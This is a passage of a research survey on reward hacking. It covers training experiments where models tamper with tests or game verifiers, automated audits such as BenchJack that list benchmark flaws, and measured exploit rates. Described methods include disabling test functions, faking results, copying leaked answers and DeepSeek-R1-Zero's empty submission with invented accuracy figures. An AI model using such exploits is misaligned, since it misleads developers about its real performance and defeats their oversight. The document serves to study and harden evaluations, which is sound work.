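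MONA removed the hints, but they returned when approval for a summary depended on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading it. The copy was not being trained, but the model in training could still learn which tone would lead to the rewarded decision. Farquhar and colleagues describe their approach as similar to decoupled approval, which they think makes stronger assumptions. Both methods require that feedback on an action not depend on how the action affects the source of the feedback.

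### Two ways to tamper with an arithmetic task

Most of these environments offer one obvious way to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) offers two, so researchers can see whether a model that tampers uses both. The model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, using each once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, the answer is 3 × 5 + 7. One file contains the problem and a space for the answer, another contains the test, and the model can rewrite both. It can change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, or change the test so that it always passes. Training rewards passing the test, while the researchers separately check the answer against the original problem.

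Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to tamper. The other six got better at arithmetic, although they had the same files and the same two ways to cheat.

The researchers then added a common preliminary step, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by tampering. After learning to imitate the solutions, the models still almost never tampered, but some quickly began to do so during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned to do the arithmetic honestly in the first experiment, ended up tampering in 96.3% of its runs. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples but continued to solve the problems honestly.

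Each model that tampered relied almost entirely on one of the two methods. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to tamper without any examples, changed the target in every tampered run and never touched the test file. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test. Changing the target seems harder, because the model still has to work out what its own expression equals, while a disabled test accepts anything. Yet the smaller model either never found the easier method or never came to prefer it. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught the larger model a particular method as well as a general tendency to cheat. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size.

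Khalifa and colleagues also tested sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were tampered. A larger share led to earlier tampering in all three small models they tested. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a tampering rate of about 80% whatever the share. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly half with the larger ones.

The most effective remedy was to remove the tampered examples before the imitation step. When Khalifa and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never tampered during reinforcement learning, and its rate of correct answers rose to about 78%, the highest in any of their conditions. The model could still edit both files, so the difference came from what it had learned to try.

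They also tested penalties that made tampering pay less. A correct answer earned 1, a tampered pass earned 1 − p and a failure earned nothing. A model that answers correctly with probability s then gains from tampering only if

1 − p > s

With a penalty of 0.25, this holds for problems that the model solves less than 75% of the time, and with a penalty of 0.75, only for those it solves less than 25% of the time. All the penalties brought tampering below 20%, though larger ones were more effective, and the rate of correct answers recovered. Instructions not to modify the tests also reduced tampering, but the stricter version reduced correct answers to zero. A low rate of tampering can therefore mean that the model has stopped succeeding by any method.

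*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment and added a second reward, learned from demonstrations, that favours answers resembling them. The model soon learned to tamper when the test was its only reward, but with both rewards it tampered very little and solved nearly as many problems as a model trained on the true reward. This happened even though 10% of the demonstrations contained tampering, whereas 1.2% had been enough to start it in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues. The demonstrations probably helped because most of them contained no tampering and they influenced the reward throughout training.

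### Listing the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies gaming in a task where the model has no files to edit. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier, the program that checks the answer, applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with their known directions, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains. Because the prompt gives the directions, writing the list takes almost no reasoning, however complicated the true rule is.

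To prevent this, Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name before checking the answer, so that a list of names would fail but a rule about red cars would still work. They then trained two copies of a model with seven billion parameters for about 500 steps, one with each verifier, and kept everything else the same.

When training used the original verifier, the model's scores under the two checks stayed close until about step 250. The rewarded score then kept rising while the score under the stricter check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. When training used the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that having a way to exploit the verifier causes a model to exploit it, although it comes from one pair of runs with a small model.

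Longer training can also lead to the behaviour. Helff and colleagues found no lists among 1,000 answers from Olmo-3-32B, but 13 from Olmo-3.1-32B, which had more reinforcement learning under the same set-up. Both rates are low, but the difference is hard to reconcile with a simple count of routes, since the later model faced the same tasks.

There are many ways to write such a list. GPT-5 disguised one as a rule that named specific cars. A single change to the verifier made all these versions fail, because they all depended on the names.

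### When the first attempts fail

Tampering can be possible but still difficult. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their programs. A model earned a reward of 0.5 for a program that compiled and another 3 if the tests passed. The prompts never suggested changing the tests.

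From the first step, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but they mostly failed because their new tests still checked for specific answers, which their own programs got wrong. After about ten steps they went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success because the problems were hard. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with statements that only printed a message. These tests passed whatever the program did, and this strategy soon dominated. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

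Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in between taught the models what a passing answer looks like. Alternatively, the printing trick may have been rare at first and needed time to spread after a few attempts succeeded. In either case, the models found a poor method of rewriting the tests before they found a good one.

Wu and Tang then changed how much reward honest work produced. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly and never returned to tampering, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of the problems, did return to it. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to tampering. The tampering route was the same throughout, so its success depended on how often honest work was rewarded.

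### Routes the agent never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what an agent does. The experiments by Khalifa and colleagues and by Wu and Tang use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes this easy to see. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

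Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If none of the attempts involves tampering, comparing them gives no information about tampering, however much reward it would have earned.

The size of the advantage also depends on the other attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, an attempt that passes by tampering has an advantage of about 3.9 if all the others fail. If eight others pass without tampering, its advantage drops to about 0.9, and those eight get the same advantage. If all 16 pass, no attempt has an advantage and the model doesn't change. A single successful exploit therefore has the most influence on problems that the model can't otherwise solve, which fits what Wu and Tang found.

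A mistake in the loan experiment shows how prior habits limit what an agent tries. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the easiest way for the model to earn more was to mention the applicant's nationality openly. The model didn't learn to do this and kept hinting at nationality through its tone. The researchers think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before training began.

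Researchers disagree about how much of the cheating comes from the model's earlier training and how much from reinforcement learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) distinguishes two accounts. In one, reinforcement learning works well even when the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, and a model that cheats learned to do so in earlier training. In the other, reinforcement learning amplifies cheating. The arithmetic experiments support parts of both. Six of eight models didn't cheat without examples to imitate, but in the models that learned to cheat after imitation, reinforcement learning raised the rate of cheating from near zero to a high level.

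*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), the largest study of this process, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems. In one version the model could supply its own test function, and in the other it could see some of the tests and copy their answers into its program. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the attempts exploited the flaw.

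Deng and colleagues found that a model that cheats more often at the start doesn't always reach this point sooner. Some models with a higher initial rate took much longer, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. More attempts per problem could make the onset come sooner. If an exploit turns up in one attempt out of 1,000, a group of 16 attempts contains it 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 contains it 6.2%.

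The onset also came earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems together late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. They used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose four orders that would delay the onset. In real training, these delayed it by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders. The problems and the flaw were the same in each case.

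In the version with visible tests, many programs at the start passed those tests but were wrong in some ordinary way. Programs with copied answers were much rarer, yet they came to dominate. One probable reason is that a particular mistake passes the tests only on a particular problem, while copying answers works on any problem with visible tests. The simulator estimates how strongly rewarding an exploit on one problem encourages exploits on others. On the problem with the strongest estimated effect, a program had returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

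Training on one exploit can also make an agent more likely to try exploits it hasn't met before. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the models could see some tests but couldn't disable them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned in training to cheat by editing a test file, but here it cheated by writing the expected answers into its programs. Among its programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before that training to 38% after it.

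Some exploits take longer to discover than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced six exploits, each based on a different grading bias. Models tended to exploit a bias towards a certain tone or certain words early in training, and a bias towards self-praise later. A similar delay can occur without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), already trained models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. They often took several games to discover that they could find the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

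### What the experiments can count

Researchers chose the routes in all these environments, and often included one of each kind. Wu and Tang stress that they gave their models access to the tests to study tampering, and that real systems don't usually allow this access. The results therefore show which of the available routes an agent learns, and under what conditions, but not whether measurement-side routes outnumber outcome routes in ordinary software.

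These experiments also test whether the number of routes determines the result. For each experiment, the table gives one case in which the agent cheated often and another in which the same routes were available but it cheated less.

| Experiment | Outcome routes | Measurement-side routes | Frequent cheating | Less cheating with the same routes open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (Farquhar and colleagues; rates from Heath) | 1 | 1 | 91.5% with ordinary training | 0% with MONA |
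| Arithmetic (Khalifa and colleagues) | 1 | 2 | 96.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after imitation | Near 0% for the same model after imitating only honest examples |
| Trains (Helff and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | Gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 after 500 steps | Almost no gap in the first 250 steps |
| Programs (Wu and Tang) | 1 | 1 | Dominant for Phi-4-mini on medium and hard problems | No return to tampering on easy and medium problems |

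If agents chose at random among routes, the camera agent would cheat half the time and the arithmetic model two thirds of the time. The actual rates of cheating range from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the training method, the examples the model has imitated, the length of training and the difficulty of the honest work. The counts in the table are also coarse, because "rewriting the tests" covers both the method that failed and the one that worked.

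None of these experiments adds ways to tamper with the measurement one at a time while keeping the intended task and the starting model the same, so they don't test whether an agent finds an exploit sooner when more of them are available.

### Grading in a separate environment

Developers can remove many tampering routes by having the grader test the agent's finished work in a separate environment that the agent can't reach. Changes the agent made to test files or installed software in its own environment then don't affect the score.

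Some companies now guard against tampering in large training runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. On software tasks, the company tested the model's patches in a separate environment. It also removed later versions of the code from the task files, since these could have given away the solution. On command-line tasks, the grader at first shared the agent's environment. Reflection AI found that this generally failed to prevent reward hacking, so it separated the two.

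Some forms of separation help more than others. *BenchShield* (2026) examined evaluation systems and found that a separate grading environment removed between 82% and 95% of the exposed cases in four of its categories. Making the task files read-only removed far fewer, only a third in one category, because an agent could still, for example, alter the software that the tests load or write to protected files through a running service.

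Even when the agent and the grader run in separate environments, tampering is possible when files pass between them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a list of the files that may pass from the agent to the grader. If the list is too broad, altered test inputs or programs can get through with the finished work. The grader also has to run the agent's code, which could then interfere with the grading. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) runs the code in a restricted area without access to the hidden test cases or the scoring program. Each test runs as its own process and can return only its own answer, so the code can't print a false report that all the tests passed.

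Separation does not prevent gaming, because a program with copied answers passes weak tests in any environment. A list of eastbound trains satisfied the original verifier without tampering with it. Reflection AI therefore added other checks. An adversarial agent tried to pass the command-line tasks without solving them, and the company discarded every task where the agent succeeded. During training, an AI judge examined solutions that had passed their tests, and a solution it identified as a hack earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. The company had to update the judge's instructions repeatedly during the run because the model kept finding new exploits.

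## Audits that list the flaws in evaluation systems

Researchers built the routes in these training experiments on purpose, but evaluation systems also contain unintended ones. Since 2025, several groups have tried to list them. Most of this work concerns benchmarks for AI agents, which are sets of tasks with software that grades the results.

### An automated audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues came closest to directly counting the ways to raise a score through flaws in how it is measured. They built an automated auditor called BenchJack, which takes a coding agent through three stages. The agent first reads a benchmark's code and works out where a tested model's output reaches the grader. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw and records which tasks each one affects. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way, can't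 change the grader beforehand, and can use only actions open to a tested model. However, the auditor can read the grader's code, which a tested model often can't.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks, which cover software repair, machine learning, web browsing, desktop use and network management, among other things. Its exploits solved no tasks, but they got credit for every task on six of the benchmarks and for between about 90% and 99% of tasks on three more. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on 300 of 903 tasks.

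The table lists the eight classes of flaw and which part of the coding agent's chain (program, test results, log, verdict, reported score) each one exposes.

| Class | What is wrong | Exposed part of the chain | Usual kind of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | Test results and everything after them | Tampering |
| Leaked answers | The agent can reach the reference answers | The submitted work itself | Depends on the goal |
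| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as code | Verdict and whatever else the grader controls | Tampering |
| Unprotected AI judge | A model that grades answers may take part of an answer as an instruction | Verdict | Between tampering and gaming |
| Weak string matching | A loose comparison of texts accepts wrong answers | Verdict | Gaming |
| Gaps in scoring logic | Some cases skip a check or pass by default | Verdict | Gaming |
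| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results or files that the agent can alter | Log or reported score | Tampering |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | None directly, but it makes other flaws easier to use | Tampering |

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use a flaw in SWE-bench Verified as their example of an isolation failure, but they place the same benchmark under trust in untrusted output in their list of major flaws. Both labels fit because the agent can alter the test record from inside the shared container.

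### Number and reach

The reach of a flaw is the share of tasks on which an agent can exploit it. BenchJack's exploits worked on about 93% of the ten benchmarks' tasks, which number about 8,600. If each of the 219 flaws had affected only one task, at most 2.5% of the tasks would have been exploitable.

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than flaws in scoring logic, but one isolation failure could often defeat a whole benchmark. Scoring flaws usually needed a separate exploit for each case. If a designer fixed every single-task flaw but left one such isolation failure, an exploit could still reach the same score.

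The sharp split between flaws that affect one task and flaws that affect all tasks may partly result from how BenchJack records them. Its agent had instructions to enter a flaw under "all tasks" if it affected the whole benchmark, and otherwise to list the affected tasks. The agent also had instructions to construct an exploit that worked in as many cases as possible, which favours flaws that affect many tasks.

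In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks one at a time, without seeing the grader's code. The models found exploits for 323 tasks, or 16%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 they found exploits for 13 of 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack, which could read the code, defeated every Terminal-Bench task with one exploit. In *Terminal Wrench*, an earlier description of the same attacks, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) stress that these exploits are specific to each task and therefore harder to patch than flaws in the shared software.

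Some of the tasks had several independent exploits. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display, and agents passed by faking the installed software, the running process or the tool that reports the display's settings. Each fake was enough by itself, so there were at least three ways to pass without setting up the display, and blocking one would have left the others open.

How much an audit finds also depends on how hard it searches. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an earlier exploit agent from the group behind BenchJack scored 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. A month later, BenchJack exploited all 369 OSWorld tasks.

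### What patching achieved

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent patch each benchmark, and ran BenchJack again. The patches blocked nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before patching | Tasks exploited after one round |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
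| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a patch lasted was whether the grader's data came from a process, user account or container separate from the agent's. FrontierSWE runs the agent and then the grader in the same environment, and patching it had no effect. For SWE-bench Pro, the patches moved the program that reads the test log out of the agent's container and made the agent's workspace read-only. New exploits then worked on 171 tasks, all from Python projects, and on none of the 465 tasks from projects in other languages.

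Patches to MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, removed the private answers from the agent's environment, but an agent could still reconstruct nearly all of them from public data.

Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of patching and attacking on the four benchmarks where one round had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in OSWorld or WebArena. In the paper's summary, they give the starting share as near 100%, which is true of three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at 33%.

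### Do the routes run out?

A result of zero can be misleading, because it means only that a particular attacker found nothing more. Zhong and colleagues ran a loop in which one model attacks a benchmark, a second patches it, and a check confirms that honest solutions still pass. In one test on KernelBench, which asks for faster programs for graphics processors, the attacking model couldn't see the grader's code and the patching model couldn't reuse patches from other tasks. The loop ended after two rounds because the attacking model couldn't come up with another attack. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, still succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as before the patches.

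The same loop did much better with access to the grader's code and to patches from other tasks. From the eighth round on, none of the outside attacks in the test succeeded, including 133 that followed published exploits. But the loop's own attacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up from October 2026, ran up to 15 rounds on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and tested the results with Claude Opus 5. Before any changes, Opus 5 could exploit 87.3% of the tasks without seeing the grader's code. Moving the grader to a separate environment lowered this to 47.1%, and the patches lowered it to 17.6%. When Opus 5 could read the code, the figures were much higher:

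| Stage | Tasks exploited by Opus 5 with the grader's code |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| Separate grading environment | 99.0% |
| After 2 rounds of patches | 84.3% |
| After 5 rounds | 79.4% |
| After 10 rounds | 74.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 71.6% |

The first two rounds lowered the share by almost 15 percentage points and the last five by only 3. The figures can't show whether progress slowed because these tasks have a very large supply of exploits or because the model that searched for them during the loop, which was weaker than Opus 5, had reached its limit.

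The study follows one task, fixing a calculation in an astronomy library, through several rounds of repairs. Once the grader was separated from the agent, the attacker replaced the tests that were copied over along with the agent's files. After a patch stopped this, the attacker disabled the function that the tests used to compare results, and then disabled its replacement. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases or ended the tests early. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final version, although it could read the code.

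Changing the grader can't close every exploit. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Ordinary deletion looks exactly the same from inside the container, so the grader would need access to the underlying storage to tell whether the agent had overwritten the file first.

The number of ways to raise a measure without achieving its goal therefore depends heavily on how the evaluation is designed. If an agent controls the software that produces the evaluation record, each patch tends to leave another flaw to exploit. Separating the agent from that software can remove many of these flaws at once.

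### Flaws that shut out honest work

If a grader rejects everything, there is no way to raise the score, with or without achieving the goal. Zhong and colleagues accidentally built such a grader. To save computing time on KernelBench, they checked each patch against a single reference solution, which didn't use the standard way of submitting code. The final patches blocked every attack in the test and every honest solution. After they relaxed two of the defences, between 92% and 98% of honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

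On Terminal-Bench, a model was used to check for this problem, but the pass rate for honest attempts still fell from 76% to 65%, while the success rate of attacks by a stronger model fell from 39% to 17%. The October study used stricter checks, and the honest pass rate hardly changed. Without those checks, it fell from 93% to 71%.

Wang and colleagues don't report how honest agents scored after their patches, some of which must have stopped honest agents from passing tasks. One OSWorld patch gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the virtual machine that the agent controls, so no agent can pass those tasks any more. The fall to zero exploitable tasks is therefore less impressive.

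Audits of tests often find more flaws that reject good work than flaws that accept bad work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description hadn't mentioned. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence of tests that accept incorrect solutions, but its main finding was that tests rejected correct ones. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, the audit provides little evidence about tests that are too easy to pass.

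OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers both kinds of flaw in SWE-bench Pro. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of its 731 tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken. Most of these had overly strict tests or vague or misleading instructions. Tests that would let an incomplete repair pass were the main problem in only 4.1% of all tasks in the first review and 9.4% in the second. OpenAI withdrew its advice to use the benchmark.

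BenchJack exploited all 731 of these tasks. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's reviewers checked whether the tests and instructions suited each task, while BenchJack attacked the software that runs the tests. A task with excellent tests is still exploitable if the agent can alter the test results.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, agents' scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, which suggests that the old version had rejected many legitimate solutions.

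### The missing count of honest solutions

BenchJack's list doesn't show that measurement-side routes outnumber outcome routes, because the auditor looked only for exploits. Nearly every task presumably has at least one honest solution, so a crude count gives about 8,600 honest solutions against 219 flaws. That count doesn't settle the question either, since a flaw can cover thousands of tasks and a task can have countless correct solutions. The totals depend on how finely someone divides the flaws and solutions, as with nodes in a causal graph.

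The 219 flaws also can't be counted as 219 working exploits, because BenchJack recorded them before testing any exploit and then had to build only one per benchmark. Some flaws, such as unnecessary internet access, may be useless without another flaw. An exploit that needs three flaws together counts as one minimal sufficient set, and a single flaw may allow many different exploits.

A count of exploitable tasks can change without new evidence. The three papers on the command-line attacks all describe 3,632 successful exploit runs, but they count 331, 323 and 409 exploitable tasks. The count for one family of benchmarks rose from 85 in the second paper to 171 in the third. Those benchmarks share many tasks, so the change may come from how the researchers matched duplicates.

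*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting both sides, although it counts submissions instead of routes. The team collected 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by 30 leading agents. They used language models to write plausible but wrong patches, then added tests that would catch them. This strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks, compared with only 10 in *UTBoost*. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%, and the top-ranked agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Among submissions that had passed, apparently correct ones therefore outnumbered wrong ones by about four to one. The ratio could be off in either direction, since the new tests may still miss errors or reject correct patches.

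Zhong and colleagues instructed models to pass without solving the task, yet a judging model classified a quarter of the 4,848 passing runs as honest solutions. Exploits outnumbered honest solutions by three to one, but only because the researchers had asked for exploits. BenchJack's results likewise show what an agent could do, and Wang and colleagues note that these results don't show how often models use such flaws in ordinary evaluations.

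### When a leaked answer is correct

Leaked answers, like the identifiers that o3 copied from a grader's file, are hard to classify as either achieving the goal or only raising the measure. In WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, BenchJack's exploit read the reference answers from files that the agent's browser could open. For 335 of the 812 tasks, the grader checks only the text of the answer, and a correct copied answer would be as useful to a user as one found by browsing.

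Answers can also leak through the internet. In some cybersecurity exercises, an agent has to find a hidden string. NIST, the US standards agency, identified three cases in which GPT-5 found the solution to such an exercise online.

A model can also memorize leaked answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

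In MLE-bench, copied answers are useless even to a developer who cares only about results. The task in a competition is to build a model that can make predictions about new data, and the grader checks the model's predictions on a set of test items. An agent that submits the leaked labels for those items gets a perfect score without producing anything that could label new ones.

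## How often AI agents exploit the evaluation

To measure how often agents use flaws like the 219 that BenchJack listed, researchers give agents tasks, record what they do and calculate an exploit rate. This rate depends on the task, the instructions and the definition of an exploit, as well as on the agent.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark measures how often agents take shortcuts on tasks they could also do honestly. In the data-pipeline tasks, an agent cleans raw data, trains a prediction model on it and evaluates the model. In the log-forensics tasks, it traces a fault through a service log and writes a script to fix it. The other two families of tasks are making a program run faster and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each of the four families has six steps, which an agent can get separately or as a chain in which later steps use earlier results.

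The agent has a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task, and its instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman modelled the environment on common practice, so the agent can access grading scripts and other files it doesn't need. After each run, a program applies fixed rules to the record of the agent's actions and sorts any exploits into six categories.

| Category | What the agent does | Usual kind of route |
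|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes answers from files that lie next to the task | Depends on the goal |
| Tampering | Changes the grading code, its settings or protected files | Tampering |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips a step and invents its result | Mostly gaming |
| Parser exploit | Submits output with the right format but without the content | Gaming |
| Special-casing | Writes the answers to visible checks into its program | Gaming |
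| Denial of evaluation | Crashes or stalls the grader | Tampering, but it earns no credit |

In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the script that checks submissions, found that the script never opens the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures. The submission passed the visible checks. Sequence manipulation of this kind made up 31% of all exploits, leakage 24% and tampering 19%, so most exploits did not involve changing the grading software.

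Thaman checked the rules by reading 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But finding none in 50 runs doesn't rule out exploits in about 6% of unflagged runs, which is higher than the exploit rates of eight of the 13 models.

A separate grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the answers, so the exploit rate doesn't show how many successes were honest. o3 gave a correct result in 87.9% of its runs and used an exploit in 11.8%. Thaman doesn't report how many runs did both, so the share of correct runs that involved an exploit could be anywhere from zero, if all the exploits occurred in the 12.1% of runs that failed, to about 13%, if they all occurred in correct runs. The exploit rate also includes attempts that gained the agent nothing, such as crashing the grader.

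### Harder work with the same exploits

Each step of the benchmark has a standard and a hard variant. The hard variants have two to ten times as much data, more misleading files, tighter time and memory limits, and additional hidden checks. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs was 12 on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. According to Thaman, the available exploits were the same in both.

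Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, and their average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. The rates would not have changed if they depended only on how many exploits exist.

One possible explanation, which Thaman favours, is that an exploit becomes more attractive when honest work requires more effort. The agent that takes the easiest sufficient route would behave like this. But a longer run also gives an agent more occasions to come across an exploit, even if it never compares the effort. Suppose that every tool call carries the same small risk. A model with an exploit rate of r on standard tasks would then have a rate on hard tasks of

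1 − (1 − r)^(23/12)

The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for each model.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Hard tasks, if the risk per tool call were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
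| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the seven models that exploited most often, longer runs could account for nearly all of the increase. For the other six, the rate on hard tasks is at least twice what longer runs would produce, which fits Thaman's explanation better. But those six increases come from few exploits, and Thaman warns that increases from a rate near zero aren't statistically significant for single models. The calculation is also rough because it uses the same median number of tool calls for every model.

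Under either explanation, the rates rose because the honest work changed, not because the agents had more exploits to choose from. But the hard variants don't fully separate these two causes. They contain more decoy files, and Thaman elsewhere lists decoys with cached answers among the things an agent might misuse, so some hard tasks may offer more opportunities for leakage. However, their stricter formats and additional hidden checks make some exploits less likely to succeed.

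Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, then jumped at five and levelled off. A constant risk per step would have produced a steady rise. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first in each family to be graded on criteria the agent can't check, such as a model's accuracy on hidden data. Agents may therefore be less inclined to work honestly when they can't tell whether they have succeeded, even if the work takes no more effort.

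### Making the exploits harder

Thaman also ran the opposite experiment, which kept the legitimate work the same and made exploiting harder. One change removed the agent's access to files it didn't need, and another varied file names and intermediate results from run to run. A third protected the grader and made it reject any output in the wrong format. The last added checks that the agent had done each step. With all four changes, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

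Each change also lowered the rate by itself. Protecting the grader reduced it to 3.8%, removing files to 4.1%, checking the steps to 4.4% and varying the names to 5.2%. The four reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the starting rate, so some of the changes must block the same exploits.

The steady success rate shows that the agents seldom needed an exploit to get a correct result. Either they could do the work honestly once the exploit was gone, or the runs with exploits had mostly failed anyway. Unlike the hard variants, this experiment can't separate the number of exploits from their difficulty, because the changes removed some exploits and made others harder.

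The starting rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average for standard tasks, and Thaman doesn't explain why. The hardening runs may have included hard tasks or chains.

The samples are small because each run cost between $5 and $50. Thaman's confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 steps and chains per model, or roughly 70 per family. At that size, a single exploit in one family would give a rate of about 1.4%. Thaman lists 0.4% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3 in two of the families, so those figures can't be simple shares of the runs described. The large gaps between models are more reliable than the order of the models below 1%.

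The effect of training is also uncertain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited the evaluation more often than DeepSeek-V3 in all four families, and Thaman finds that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that depend more on reinforcement learning also have higher rates. But Thaman had training documentation only for the DeepSeek pair. The other models may also differ in ability and training data, and how much each depends on reinforcement learning is partly a judgement.

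### Tasks on which honest work doesn't pay

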